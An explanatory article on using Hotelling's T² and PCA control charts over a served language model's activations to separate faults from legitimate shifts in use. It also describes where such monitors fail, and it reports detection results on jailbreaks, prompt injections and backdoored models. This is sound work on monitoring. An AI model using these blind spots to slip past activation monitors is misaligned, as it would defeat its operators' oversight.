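# Can Hotelling's T² on a deployed language model's activations tell transient faults from legitimate new operating regimes?

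## What the chart measures and what it is asked to decide

Hotelling's T² combines many correlated measurements into one number that shows how far a new observation lies from earlier ones, adjusted for how those earlier ones varied. Engineers plot it over time on a control chart, with a line above which someone must investigate. Chemical plants have used such charts since the early 1990s to monitor reactors with hundreds of temperature, pressure and flow readings.

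A large language model in service produces a similar stream. The model is a neural network that takes in text in small pieces, called tokens, and predicts the next one. Along the way it computes long lists of numbers, which an operator can chart much as a plant engineer charts temperatures. The hope is that the chart would help distinguish a passing malfunction from a lasting change in use that the operator does not want to reverse. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a study that tests how well the industrial form of this chart makes that distinction on a live language model service. The evidence comes mostly from factories and from language model detectors that share part of the calculation.

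### What an activation is, and why anyone would record it

A language model is a stack of layers, each of which takes in one vector (a list of numbers) per token and outputs another. An activation is one of these vectors, computed at a given layer and token position. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, write it as $x_{i,j} \in \mathbb{R}^d$, the hidden state for token $j$ of prompt $i$ at one fixed layer, which they take from the middle of the model. The width $d$ is in the thousands in large models, so even a short prompt yields many numbers.

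These numbers take almost no extra computation, because the model already computes them to answer. Kramár and colleagues work on probes, small classifiers that take activations as input, and Google now runs such probes in Gemini to catch misuse. Having a second, equally capable model read every exchange instead could double the cost. Getting the numbers out of a busy server takes more engineering. *Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) describes a software library that does this. At every step, the library has to work out which row of a shared computation belongs to which user's request.

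Khatri argues for monitoring activations because they carry information the output text lacks. Simple classifiers on activations can detect whether a model treats a statement as true, or whether someone has planted a backdoor in the model, before it writes any text. Kourti and MacGregor (1995) make a similar argument about industrial processes in *Process analysis, monitoring and diagnosis, using multivariate projection methods*. Laboratory measurements of a finished product come late and cover only a few properties, while an upset in the process shows up immediately in the temperatures and flows. In their example, nylon manufacturers charted relative viscosity, but the amine groups at the ends of the polymer chains affect how nylon takes dye, and a problem there would never show on the viscosity chart. Similarly, an operator who charts only refusal rates and answer lengths could miss problems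 that would show in the activations.

Malinovskaya, Mozharovskyi and Otto (2022), in *Statistical process monitoring of artificial neural networks*, have already run control charts on an intermediate layer of classification networks. Their charts rank each observation by how central it is among the reference points, which requires no assumption about the shape of the data. They argue that the raw input has too many features to chart and that the output often holds too little information. The argument about outputs only partly applies to language models, because there is much more to measure in the paragraphs a language model writes than in a classifier's few class scores.

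*Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) also treats monitoring a deployed model as a process control problem, but it would base the monitoring on the observable record of prompts, responses and feedback. It treats internal representations as an optional refinement because they are specific to one model and often inaccessible. An operator who hosts the model can access them, but the first objection is harder to answer, because a new version of the model computes different activations for the same text and the old baseline may then be worthless. A shift in activations also doesn't establish that answers got worse, so it makes sense to use the chart alongside the output measures.

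At least for prompts, there is little reason to worry that identical text will give noticeably different activations when the server groups its requests differently, which would make the measurements unreliable. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) reports that changes in batch size and numerical precision flipped 0.076% of probe verdicts at the prompt, compared with 12.9% where the generated text had itself diverged. This doesn't guarantee that T² is equally stable, because T² combines many directions, whereas a probe reduces an activation to one verdict.

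### Distance from a cloud of points

Suppose the operator collects $n$ activations $x_1, \dots, x_n$ while the service is healthy. This is the reference set. Its mean is the centre of the cloud,

$$\bar{x} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i ,$$

and its covariance matrix describes the cloud's shape:

$$S = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i-\bar{x})(x_i-\bar{x})^{\top}.$$

The diagonal of $S$ holds the variance of each coordinate, and the other entries record how pairs of coordinates move together. For a new activation $x$, Hotelling's statistic is

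$$T^2 = (x-\bar{x})^{\top} S^{-1} (x-\bar{x}).$$

This is the squared Mahalanobis distance from $x$ to the centre. Because of the inverse matrix, a step in a direction where healthy data vary little counts for more than an equal step in a direction where they vary a lot.

T² can detect an unusual combination of coordinates even when each coordinate is within its normal range. If two coordinates each have a standard deviation of 1 and their correlation is 0.8, the healthy points form a narrow ellipse that rises from lower left to upper right. A new observation P at (2, 2) lies along the ellipse. Another, Q, at (1.5, −1.5) is nearer the centre by ordinary distance but lies across the ellipse, where healthy points almost never fall. T² is 4.4 for P and 22.5 for Q. If healthy data follow a normal distribution, about one healthy observation in nine exceeds P's value and about one in 77,000 exceeds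 Q's. Separate charts for each coordinate, with the usual limits at three standard deviations, would flag neither point.

MacGregor and Kourti (1995) illustrate the same point with a customer complaint in *Statistical Process Control of Multivariate Processes*. The customer complains about one lot whose two measured properties are both well within their limits, after accepting other lots without complaint whose properties were much further from target. Only the joint plot explains the complaint, because it shows that the rejected lot lies outside the ellipse.

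### Principal components and what they leave out

The formula for T² becomes unreliable with thousands of coordinates. Many coordinates rise and fall together, so the reference set has almost no variance in some directions, and inverting $S$ amounts to dividing by nearly zero. A tiny, meaningless change in such a direction then sets off the alarm. If there are no more reference observations than coordinates, $S$ has no inverse.

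Principal component analysis (PCA) offers a way round this. It finds the direction $p_1$, of unit length, along which the reference data vary most, then the direction $p_2$ at right angles to it along which they vary most of what remains, and so on. The coordinate of an observation along component $a$ is its score,

$$t_a = p_a^{\top}(x-\bar{x}),$$

and $\lambda_a$ denotes the variance of that score in the reference set. Engineers keep the first $A$ components and compute

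$$T_A^2 = \sum_{a=1}^{A} \frac{t_a^2}{\lambda_a}.$$

If they keep every component, and $S$ has an inverse, this equals the earlier formula exactly. When they drop some, part of each observation goes missing, and a second statistic, the squared prediction error or SPE, measures the missing part:

$$\mathrm{SPE} = \Big\lVert (x-\bar{x}) - \sum_{a=1}^{A} t_a\,p_a \Big\rVert^2 .$$

In the two-point example, the first component runs along the ellipse, with variance 1.8, and the second runs across it, with variance 0.2. If we keep only the first component, P still has a T² of 4.4, and its SPE is zero. Q's T² falls from 22.5 to zero because Q has no displacement along the ellipse. Its deviation appears entirely in its SPE, which is 4.5, compared with an average of 0.2 for healthy points. MacGregor and Kourti insist on running both charts because T² alone would miss Q, the more suspicious of the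 two points.

The plant simulations give little support for reading a high T² as "more of something familiar" and a high SPE as "something broken". Kourti and MacGregor simulated a polyethylene reactor with fouling, a build-up of deposits, in its first zone; the SPE chart alarmed promptly and the T² chart only later. When MacGregor and Kourti put the fouling in the second zone, both charts responded quickly. (Both simulations used partial least squares, a method related to PCA that also uses product quality data.) The same type of fault therefore left a different pattern on the two charts depending on where in the reactor it occurred. A welcome novelty, such as a language absent from the reference set, could also raise SPE just as a fault does.

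### From bombsights to chemical plants

Walter Shewhart, an engineer at Bell Laboratories, introduced the control chart in 1924. He separated common causes, the background variation always present in a process, from special causes, which warrant investigation. Each of his charts tracked one quantity. *The Generalization of Student's Ratio* (Hotelling, 1931) extended Student's t-test to correlated measurements, providing the T² statistic for several quantities. Hotelling introduced principal components in 1933 and, as Sampson recounts in *Hotelling, Harold*, developed multivariate control charts as part of the wartime Statistical Research Group at Columbia University.

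In wartime tests of bombsights, each bomb missed by some distance along the line of flight and some distance to the side, and the inspectors needed a rule for calling a miss abnormal. Hotelling's *A Generalized T Test and Measure of Multivariate Dispersion* explains why an ellipse around the target is a better boundary than a circle. Sideways errors were normally larger, so an ellipse can hold the same 99% of normal bombs in a smaller area, which will tend to let fewer abnormal bombs through. Hotelling cautions that this holds for a very wide class of abnormalities but not all, and that someone who knows exactly what the defect looks like may be able to draw a better boundary. The same caution applies to other uses of T², which is meant for people who do not know in advance what will go wrong.

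By the late 1980s plant computers were logging hundreds of variables every few seconds, too many and too strongly correlated for the original formula. Around 1991 several groups of chemical engineers, including MacGregor's at McMaster University in Canada, began computing T² from the principal component scores and paired it with the SPE chart. An operator would now use the same two charts to monitor a language model.

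### Fitting on healthy data, then monitoring

Hotelling's bomb inspectors compared each new bomb with an "old sample", a record of earlier drops with the known defective bombs taken out. Bersimis, Psarakis and Panaretos (2006), in *Multivariate Statistical Process Control Charts*, describe the modern form as two phases. In Phase I the practitioner checks whether data already collected came from a process in control, and uses the data that pass to define "in control". In Phase II the practitioner checks new observations as they arrive to see whether the state of the process has changed. For a language model, Phase I means choosing a healthy period, discarding the incidents in it, and fitting the mean, the components and the control limit, the value above which the chart alarms. Phase II means computing T² and SPE on live traffic.

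All the judgement about what counts as good is made in Phase I. MacGregor and Kourti advise building the reference from periods of good performance and leaving out any event the chart should later detect. After that, the chart measures only departure from the chosen period, which causes difficulty in any process with more than one good way of running. Kourti and MacGregor describe fifteen days of data from a refinery with more than 300 process variables and 11 grades of product. On a plot of the scores, the hours fell into about five clusters, and the refinery ran stably in each for several days before moving to the next. A chart fitted only to the first cluster would very likely have signalled an alarm for most of the fifteen days.

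How to respond to an alarm is a separate design choice, and some designers make it in advance. *A Continual Validation, Updating, and Decision-Making Framework for Self-Adaptive Digital Twins* (2026) uses a two-phase T² chart to monitor a machine-learning model for drift in additive manufacturing (industrial 3D printing). When T² crosses the limit, the system pauses monitoring and starts fine-tuning the model. This treats an alarm as a change to adapt to, which is reasonable if operating conditions have changed but unhelpful if a sensor has come loose.

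### Duration and acceptability

An alarm therefore doesn't settle how long the departure from the reference will last or whether the operator would accept it. A short excursion ends by itself within a stated number of observations, while a lasting change persists beyond that number, whatever its cause. A fault is a departure whose cause the operator would want to repair or block. An operating regime is a stable pattern of use and configuration with its own typical activations, and it is legitimate if the operator accepts it. Short and lasting departures can each be acceptable or unacceptable, so there are four kinds of event. The examples here are invented.

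| | Short | Lasting |
|---|---|---|
| **Fault** | A failing processor corrupts the model's arithmetic for ten minutes, then recovers. | An update wraps every prompt in the wrong formatting, and answers stay slightly worse for weeks. |
| **Legitimate** | On the afternoon of an exam, thousands of students paste in the same question. | A company opens its service in Japan, and from then on a third of its prompts are in Japanese. |

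The question of whether T² can tell transient faults from new operating regimes contrasts the failing processor with the launch in Japan. A rule that treats short events as faults and lasting events as legitimate classifies both correctly, so a trial that included only those two would find no errors. The rule gets the other two events wrong. It treats the students as a fault, so an engineer investigates them or they are blocked. It also accepts the formatting error as normal once the error outlasts the window, which is probably the worse mistake. If the operator then refits the reference, the malformed prompts become the healthy data, T² drops back below the limit, and the alarm that might have led somebody to the bug stops.

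Waiting shows how long a departure lasts but not whether it is acceptable, partly because T² doesn't record the departure's direction. Every point on the ellipse has the same T², so the Japanese prompts and the formatting error could produce equal values for equally many days. The individual scores do keep the direction, which can help a person find the cause, but whether that cause is acceptable depends on the operator.

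Detectors that do seem to separate acceptable from unacceptable inputs use information the T² chart lacks, such as labeled examples. *TrajGuard* (2026) uses a method closely related to the chart, a Mahalanobis distance in a PCA subspace of a language model's hidden states, to catch jailbreaks (prompts written to defeat a model's safeguards). But it measures distance to two clusters, one benign and one malicious, and people had to supply examples of both. Even with such labels, a detector can fail when use changes for legitimate reasons, such as when a customer starts uploading whole contracts. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short prompts did not generalize to long ones.

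Xie's account of what can change after deployment does not separate faults from legitimate new regimes. It lists shifting prompts, new user populations, evolving document collections, model updates and adversarial use, and asks whether the system has entered a new regime in every case. The responses Xie proposes range from recalibration and human review to suspending a feature. An operator would recalibrate for a new population but suspend a feature under attack, so they have to know which has happened before choosing. A fault and a legitimate change can also occur together. The launch in Japan, for example, may use the wrong formatting for its Japanese prompts, and both the new regime and the formatting fault would then contribute to a single rise in T².

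## Choosing which activations to record and fitting the reference

Before fitting a mean or a covariance, the operator has to decide which layer to read, at which token, and whether each point on the chart represents a token, a request or a minute of traffic. Each decision affects which events the chart can show, and better statistics can't recover information that wasn't recorded.

### Which layers

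A layer's output depends only on the computation that came before it. If a failing processor corrupts layer 20, layer 10 has already finished its work on that token, and its activations look normal. Each layer adds its result to a running total, so later layers carry forward most of what earlier ones computed. Recording one late layer therefore covers more of the model than recording one early layer, although an event's effect on early layers can fade before it reaches the late one.

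Min, Pham and Sun (2026), in *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models*, used the difference between consecutive layers' outputs to measure how clearly attacks on four open models stood out at each depth. Jailbreak prompts stood out most in the first few layers. Prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in a document the model reads, stood out mostly in the middle layers. Backdoors, which an attacker plants in training and later sets off with a trigger, usually stood out in late layers, although half of those in Llama-3 peaked in the middle. For one backdoor in Qwen2.5-7B, a monitor on the third-from-last layer alone missed 70% of the triggered prompts, while a monitor that combined all layers missed none. On Gemma-2 the single-layer monitor did slightly better, so a fixed choice of layer can work if it is the right one. All of these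 events are attacks, and it is unknown where a formatting bug or an arithmetic fault would show most clearly.

Recording every layer avoids having to guess which one to use, but the operator must then combine them. Joining 32 layers of 4,096 numbers end to end gives 131,072 coordinates, which makes the estimation problems below much worse, and 32 separate charts would multiply the false alarms. Min and colleagues instead compute one distance per layer and treat the distances as a vector of 28 to 48 entries, depending on the model. A few hundred examples are enough to estimate a covariance matrix for a vector of that size.

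Storage is a smaller problem. Activations from all the layers of such a model take about half a megabyte per token at four bytes per number. After fitting the reference, the operator can keep only the scores and SPE for most traffic, plus a sample of complete vectors for later refitting.

### Which tokens

In these models, a token's activation depends only on that token and the ones before it, so the last token of the prompt is the only one whose activation can reflect the whole prompt. Min and colleagues record activations at that token, which lets their monitor decide before the model generates any output. In a chat service, this token usually belongs to the fixed formatting around the user's text. It is then the same in every request, so differences in its activation come from the preceding text. An update that wrapped prompts in the wrong formatting would probably show up here too, since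 it could change the last token itself.

Activations at the last prompt token can't reveal anything that goes wrong during the answer. *TrajGuard* reports that jailbreak prompts often look benign at the end of the prompt and drift away only as the model writes. In Llama-2-7B, the drift took more than 37 tokens to become clear. TrajGuard's detector therefore reads every generated token and smooths over the latest eight with a truncated mean, which discards the extremes. Recording every token produces much more data, but tokens from the same answer aren't independent. A thousand tokens from one long answer provide much less information about normal traffic than one token from each of a thousand requests. If the reference set includes every token, long answers will dominate it.

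A third option is to average over tokens, as *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) does at the second-to-last layer, so that each input has a single vector. The average reflects broad properties of the text, such as its language and subject, but it dilutes anything brief. A 20-token malicious instruction in a 2,000-token contract accounts for only 1% of the tokens averaged. Averages also vary more for short prompts than for long ones, so a run of very short requests could raise T² even if they were otherwise normal.

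### One request or a minute of traffic

The operator can chart each request separately or average the activations of all requests in, say, a minute. If the $m$ requests in a batch are independent and their mean is $\bar{y}$, the covariance of that mean is $S/m$, and the statistic becomes

$$T^2 = m\,(\bar{y}-\bar{x})^{\top} S^{-1} (\bar{y}-\bar{x}).$$

The factor $m$ makes small shared shifts visible. On a chart with ten components, healthy T² averages 10 and, for normally distributed data, has a standard deviation of about 4.5. If every request shifts along one component by half of that component's standard deviation, as might happen when a new group of customers arrives, the average T² of single requests rises to 10.25, a change too small to notice against that spread. With batches of 100, the average rises to 35.

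A single bad request, by contrast, is easier to detect on its own than in a batch average. If its T² is 400, it stands out on a chart of single requests, but when averaged with 99 healthy requests it adds only about 4 to the batch's T², well within the normal scatter. An operator who wants to catch both isolated failures and changes in traffic therefore needs both charts.

In real traffic, requests that arrive together often resemble each other, so batch means vary more than $S/m$ implies. One automated agent may send forty nearly identical requests in a minute, and the mix of users at three in the morning differs from the mix at noon. A chart built on $S/m$ would therefore alarm constantly. A better approach is to compute the batch means over the reference period and fit the covariance to those. A week of one-minute batches gives 10,080 means, though means from neighbouring minutes are not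 independent.

### Why a few hundred examples are too few

A covariance matrix for 4,096 coordinates has about 8.4 million distinct entries, but 200 activations supply only about 820,000 numbers. Once we subtract their mean, the activations span at most 199 directions. The estimated variance is zero in at least 3,897 directions, so the matrix has no inverse.

When the covariance matrix has no inverse, software often substitutes a pseudoinverse, which ignores directions in which the reference data don't vary, so a fault in one of those directions adds nothing to T². *Few-Shot Out of Domain Intent Detection with Covariance Corrected Mahalanobis Distance* (2026) reports that a Mahalanobis detector on a language model's last hidden layer performed poorly when the covariance was estimated from 60 examples, and gives the lack of an inverse as one cause.

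Even when the estimated covariance matrix can be inverted, the inverse can still be badly wrong. With 200 reference examples and 100 normally distributed coordinates, T² on new healthy data averages about 204, when the true covariance would give 100. The average is too high because T² divides by the estimated variances, some of which are too small by chance.

PCA handles the problem by keeping only directions with enough variance to estimate. A diagonal covariance instead ignores all correlations, so the operator needs only one variance per coordinate. Min and colleagues use a diagonal covariance within each layer, with 200 examples. However, a chart that ignores correlations can't detect unusual combinations of values. In the earlier example, P now scores 8 and Q only 4.5, even though Q is the more suspicious point.

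Shrinkage is a compromise. It mixes the estimated covariance with a simple matrix that treats all directions alike:

$$S_{\text{shrunk}} = (1-\alpha)\,S + \alpha\,\frac{\operatorname{tr}(S)}{d}\,I .$$

Here $\operatorname{tr}(S)/d$ is the average variance per coordinate, $I$ is the identity matrix, and $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1. The principal directions stay the same, but each variance moves toward the average, so none can be zero if $\alpha$ is positive. In the two-point example, an $\alpha$ of 0.2 changes the variances from 1.8 and 0.2 to 1.64 and 0.36. T² rises from 4.4 to 4.9 for P and falls from 22.5 to 12.5 for Q. Q still scores higher than P, as it should, but the scores rely less on the smallest variance.

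Olivier Ledoit and Michael Wolf found a way to choose $\alpha$ from the data, by minimizing the expected squared error between the shrunken matrix and the true one. The resulting value is worth checking before trusting the chart, because an $\alpha$ of 1 would mean that the data held no usable evidence of correlation and that T² was just ordinary distance, rescaled. In one setting of *Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models* (2026), with 150 rows and only six features, $\alpha$ was 0.79.

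### A few enormous coordinates

These remedies assume that variance is spread over many directions, which isn't true of most language models. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) describes single coordinates that exceed 100 in magnitude and are at least about 1,000 times the median. LLaMA2-7B had at most four of these among roughly 40,000 values, and in Mixtral-8x7B the largest reached 7,000 when the median was around 0.3.

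The outliers occur on a few tokens, often the first, and in a few coordinates. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) explains that these coordinates rise together in nearly fixed proportions, so the outliers all lie along one direction, which PCA finds first. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) reports that the first component held between 70% and 99.9% of the variance across the middle layers of ten models.

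For example, suppose we record two coordinates for 100 tokens. Both normally vary around zero with variance 1, but on one harmless token the first coordinate is 1,000. That value raises the coordinate's mean to 10 and its variance to about 10,000, so the first principal component lies almost exactly along that coordinate and accounts for 99.99% of the total variance. Now suppose a fault pushes the first coordinate of an ordinary token to 50, which is 50 standard deviations from its usual mean. The fault adds only $(50-10)^2/10{,}000 = 0.16$ to T², while the harmless token scores 98. A chart fitted this way would miss the fault and repeatedly raise alarms on harmless tokens with extreme values.

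Rescaling each coordinate by its own standard deviation changes nothing, because T² already does that. Clipping helps somewhat, since capping every value at 10 lowers the variance to about 2 and raises the fault's score to about 49. But the harmless token also scores about 49, so the operator can't tell the two apart on the chart. Leaving that token out of both the reference and the monitoring works best in this example, because the variance returns to 1 and the fault scores 2,500.

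How easily an operator can do this depends on the model. When Delisle and Tan dropped the first token, the first component's share fell from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B but only from 99.9% to 99.7% in Qwen-2.5-7B, where other tokens also carry large values. Filtering out tokens with unusually long activation vectors can remove those. In Qwen3-8B-Base, removing the 0.8% of tokens whose vectors were more than five times the median length cut the share from 99.7% to 2.9% at layer 7. The choice of cutoff made no difference at that layer, but at layer 30 a looser cutoff of twenty times the median removed no tokens. Some outliers are milder and more widespread. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) found coordinates in GPT2-Medium that were unusually large at every token position.

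Averaging over tokens doesn't solve the problem if the average includes the first token. A first-token value of 1,000 adds 100 to the average for a ten-token prompt but only 1 for a thousand-token prompt, so the leading component would mostly measure prompt length.

Another option is to choose a layer without these values, but there are few. Sun and colleagues show that in Qwen2.5-7B the values appear by about the fifth of 28 layers and disappear only in the last two. PCA would therefore be awkward to use on the middle layer that Kramár and colleagues chose for their probes, although a trained probe can learn to ignore the dominant direction. Newer designs may avoid this problem. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) reports a largest value of 17,536 in a standard model and 378 in a version with a gate added to its attention mechanism.

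Dividing every activation by its own length also limits the effect of outliers, and many models do something similar inside each layer. But this discards overall size, so a fault that doubled every number would not show up on the chart. *PRISM* (2026) uses a gentler version. It centres and scales each layer by fixed values from its training data, then divides all the layers of one reasoning step by a single number. This preserves the relative sizes of the layers but still removes the overall size of the step. Outliers can also corrupt the recording. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (Owen, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) reports that some values in Gemma-3 exceed what the common 16-bit format float16 can hold, so a logger that used it would store infinities.

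Discarding the outliers altogether would be a mistake, because some models depend on them. When Owen and colleagues set the massive activations of LLaMA-2-7B to zero, its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose from 5 to almost 9,000. Perplexity stayed at 5 when they instead replaced those activations with their average values. Since the model depends on these values but hardly on their variation, they are a good candidate for a separate chart. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the first token's activation in Qwen3-4B kept nearly the same direction whatever the input.

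Some models begin every input with the same special token. Nothing comes before that token, so its activation can't depend on what the user wrote. If the activation changes, the model, the software or the hardware has changed. Few other activations are guaranteed to separate a change in the system from a change in use, and this one does so only if the server recomputes it instead of reusing a stored copy. It can reveal only faults that affect that token, and an intended model update would also change it.

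Shrinkage needs the same preparation. If one direction holds 99% of the variance, the average variance per coordinate is about 100 times that of a typical remaining direction. Even an $\alpha$ of 0.05 then inflates the estimated variance in such a direction about sixfold, which cuts its contribution to T² to about a sixth.

### How many components to keep

Analysts often keep enough components to cover a set share of the variance, such as 95%. With massive activations still in the data, they would keep only one component in Qwen-2.5-7B by this rule. When no single direction dominates the variance, they can need dozens or hundreds. *PluriHarms* (2026) averaged the final-layer activations of Qwen3-4B over each prompt and needed 42 components to cover 64% of the variance and 119 to cover 95%.

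The share of variance also doesn't show whether the reference set has enough data to estimate the components reliably. A direct check is to fit on one part of the healthy data and compute T² on another, preferably from a later week. On the data used for fitting, T² with $A$ components averages almost exactly $A$. If the average is much higher on the held-out data, either the smallest retained variances are unreliable or normal traffic has changed. A second held-out sample from the original week can help distinguish these causes.

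PCA ranks directions by variance, and there is no reason to expect faults to follow that ranking. Topic, style and length vary widely between healthy requests, so they probably occupy the leading components. *The Geometry of Concepts* (2024) gives a small example from the first layer of Gemma-2-2b, where the leading component of the differences between pairs of words mainly tracked how much longer one word's last token was than the other's. Min and colleagues, however, found that attacks showed up most clearly in coordinates where clean inputs vary little. A T² chart on the leading components may therefore respond mainly to changes in use and leave many faults for SPE to detect.

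SPE is poor at finding faults in the directions PCA leaves out, because it adds up raw squares without dividing by each direction's variance. Suppose PCA leaves out 3,000 independent directions, each with variance 0.01. SPE then averages 30, with a standard deviation of about 0.8. A fault that moves one of these directions by ten of its own standard deviations adds only 1 to SPE, barely more than one standard deviation of SPE. If the operator had kept that direction among 100 retained components, the same fault would have added 100 to T², which would have a standard deviation of about 14.

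One compromise is to run a second T² on the next hundred or so components after the leading ones. This would give low-variance directions their proper weight without including thousands of others that could obscure the result. The reference set must be large enough to estimate the variances of these components, which probably takes thousands of requests.

### Clusters and heavy tails

Even without the massive values, activations don't follow the normal distribution on which textbook limits for T² are based. In small open models such as GPT-2 and Pythia, the values within a layer have heavier tails, so large distances are more common in healthy data than they would be under a normal distribution. Batch means are closer to normal because averaging evens out individual extremes.

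Clusters cause a different kind of error, because T² can miss a fault that falls between them. Suppose healthy requests form two equal groups along one direction, with programming questions centered at −5 and translations at +5, each with a standard deviation of 1. The overall mean is 0 and the overall variance is 26. A corrupted activation at 0 would be five standard deviations from the mean of either group, but its T² would be zero, the lowest possible value, so the chart would not flag it.

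Several detectors therefore use more than one centre. *AdaptiveGuard* measures the distance to the mean of its safe examples and to the mean of its unsafe ones, and uses the smaller distance. *PRISM* reduces activations to 128 components and fits a Gaussian mixture, which represents the data as several overlapping ellipsoids and needs no labels to find them. Without labels, however, a recurring fault that formed a cluster in the reference data would get its own ellipsoid, and the chart would treat the fault as normal.

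### Cleaning the reference set

Faults that remain in the reference set shift its mean and inflate its variance, which makes later faults of the same kind harder to detect. Suppose a fault shifts the activations by ten standard deviations along one direction, adding 100 to T² when the reference is clean. If 2% of the reference observations contain this fault, its next occurrence adds about 32. If 10% do, it adds about 8, which is hard to distinguish from the ordinary scatter of a chart with ten components.

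A fault may be impossible to detect if the supposedly healthy examples already contain it. In one of the backdoored Llama-3 models that Min and colleagues tested, the planted behaviour also appeared on clean prompts, and the detector missed 77% of the triggered prompts. It missed an average of 4% across the other thirteen Llama-3 backdoors.

The operator's own records are the best place to start cleaning the reference data. Incident reports, software releases, hardware errors and customer complaints identify periods to leave out without using T². After a first fit, someone should inspect the observations with the highest T² and SPE, remove those with an identifiable fault, and fit again. Removing the highest values automatically, round after round, shrinks the reference until ordinary traffic looks abnormal.

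Robust estimators limit the influence of bad observations without anyone having to identify them. The simplest use the median of each coordinate in place of the mean, and a measure of spread based on medians in place of the standard deviation. The minimum covariance determinant searches for the majority of observations, often between half and three quarters, that fit in the smallest ellipsoid, and estimates the mean and covariance from those. It needs many more observations than coordinates, so the operator would apply it to PCA scores. These methods treat the minority as bad. If 10% of healthy traffic is in Japanese, a robust fit may discard all the Japanese requests, and every Japanese request will then look like a fault.

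During cleaning, as on the finished chart, distance from the centre can't separate faults from legitimate use, so a person has to read a sample of the flagged requests.

### Splitting the reference by task and language

A reference set should resemble the traffic it will be compared with. Min and colleagues found that a general collection of instructions did not work as a reference for an email assistant or for questions about code, so they had to use clean examples from each setting. Prompt length also matters, because the first token has less influence in a longer text. In Pythia-160M, the first component's share of the variance fell from 88% to 67% when Delisle and Tan lengthened the passages from 128 to 512 tokens.

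The operator can fit a separate reference for each task or language, using labels available when a request arrives, such as the customer, the product or the detected language. Activations vary less within each group, so smaller faults are easier to detect. The operator then compares a corrupted Japanese request with healthy Japanese requests, and the large spread across languages no longer lowers its T².

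Fitting a separate mean and covariance for each group takes a lot of data. Ten languages and five tasks make 50 groups, so 10,000 reference requests leave an average of 200 per group and far fewer for the rare ones. A version that needs less data gives each group its own mean but pools the deviations from those means to estimate one shared covariance, as *AdaptiveGuard* does for its two classes. All 10,000 requests then contribute to the covariance estimate. This works if the groups differ mainly in their means. If one group naturally varies much more than the rest, such as open-ended chat beside a task with short fixed answers, its healthy requests will trigger alarms too often.

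Splitting also changes how the chart responds to a new pattern of use. Suppose Japanese was 1% of the reference traffic and grows to a third after the launch in Japan. On an unsplit chart of batch means, T² rises sharply. With a separate Japanese reference, it rises only if the requests are unusual for Japanese traffic. This helps the operator distinguish a change in the mix from a fault such as wrong formatting, but only for groups the operator already had examples of. Because the split chart no longer shows changes in the mix, the operator also has to track each group's share of traffic separately.

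## Setting the control limit and reading a single alarm

Once the reference set is clean, the operator sets the control limit, the value of T² above which someone investigates. For normally distributed data, this limit depends only on the number of components, the size of the reference set and the share of healthy observations the operator accepts flagging by mistake.

### The limit for a new observation

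Suppose the operator keeps $A$ components, fits them on $n$ healthy observations and accepts a false alarm rate of $\varepsilon$. A new observation should raise an alarm when its T² exceeds

$$\frac{A(n^2-1)}{n(n-A)}\,F_{\varepsilon}(A,\;n-A).$$

Here $F_{\varepsilon}(A, n-A)$ is the value that an F-distributed variable with $A$ and $n-A$ degrees of freedom exceeds with probability $\varepsilon$. The F distribution describes ratios of estimated variances, and it applies here because T² divides by variances that the operator estimated. The formula assumes independent, normally distributed observations. It is only approximate if the same data also determined the components.

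As the reference set grows, the estimates approach the true values and the limit approaches the corresponding quantile of the chi-squared distribution with $A$ degrees of freedom. For a chart with two components, whose scores have variances 4 and 1, fitted on 500 observations with a false alarm rate of 0.005, the F quantile is 5.36 and the factor in front of it is 2.008, so the limit is about 10.75. The chi-squared limit, which would apply if the operator knew the true mean and variances, is 10.60.

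The difference between the chi-squared and F limits hardly matters with few components, but it grows as components are added. With 100 components and 1,000 reference observations, the chi-squared limit is 140 and the F limit about 159. An operator who used 140 would flag about 5% of healthy observations, ten times the planned rate.

### Why the reference data need a different limit

The F limit is too high for the observations in the reference set itself. Each of them helped determine the mean and the covariance, so it pulled the ellipse a little toward itself. A reference observation's T² can never exceed $(n-1)^2/n$, however extreme the observation, whereas a new observation's T² has no upper bound. For normal data, as Williams, Woodall and colleagues, in *On the Distribution of Hotelling's T2 Statistic*, explain, the exact distribution is a rescaled beta distribution, which gives the limit

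$$\frac{(n-1)^2}{n}\,B_{\varepsilon}\!\left(\frac{A}{2},\;\frac{n-A-1}{2}\right),$$

where $B_{\varepsilon}$ is the value that a beta-distributed variable exceeds with probability $\varepsilon$. This comes to 10.51 in the two-component example and about 137 in the larger one. The operator should use it when looking for bad observations in the reference set, and switch to the F limit for live traffic.

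Software can set the wrong control limit without anyone noticing. SAS's *The MVPMONITOR Procedure* offers beta, F and chi-squared limits and uses beta by default. It also draws a lower limit and splits the false alarm rate between the two limits, so an operator who enters 0.005 gets an upper limit set for a rate of 0.0025.

Even with the right limit, T² can miss a lasting change that occurs within the reference set. Suppose one score has a standard deviation of 1 and jumps by 10 halfway through the reference period. As with the two clusters of requests earlier, the overall variance is about 26, so nearly every observation has a T² close to 1, far below the limit of about 8. Williams and colleagues describe research showing that a larger shift in the middle of the data is even less likely to cause an alarm.

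An alternative is to estimate the covariance from the differences between successive observations. Only one difference spans the jump, so the estimated variance stays near 1.1 and a typical T² rises to about 23. Almost every observation then raises an alarm, so someone will notice that the reference contains two regimes. But this estimator is poor at finding isolated outliers, and it does badly if healthy traffic drifts slowly, as the run lengths below show.

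### Limits for data that are not normal

The heavy tails in real activations make these formulas understate the false alarm rate. If a score followed Student's t distribution with five degrees of freedom, a limit meant to flag 0.5% of healthy observations would flag about 1.5%.

The simplest remedy is to compute T² on healthy data not used in the fitting and set the limit so that 0.5% of the values lie above it. This method assumes nothing about the shape of the distribution, but it needs a lot of data. With 500 held-out observations, only two or three lie above the limit, so its position depends mostly on chance. With 10,000 independent observations, about 50 lie above it, and the true false alarm rate will usually be between 0.35% and 0.65%.

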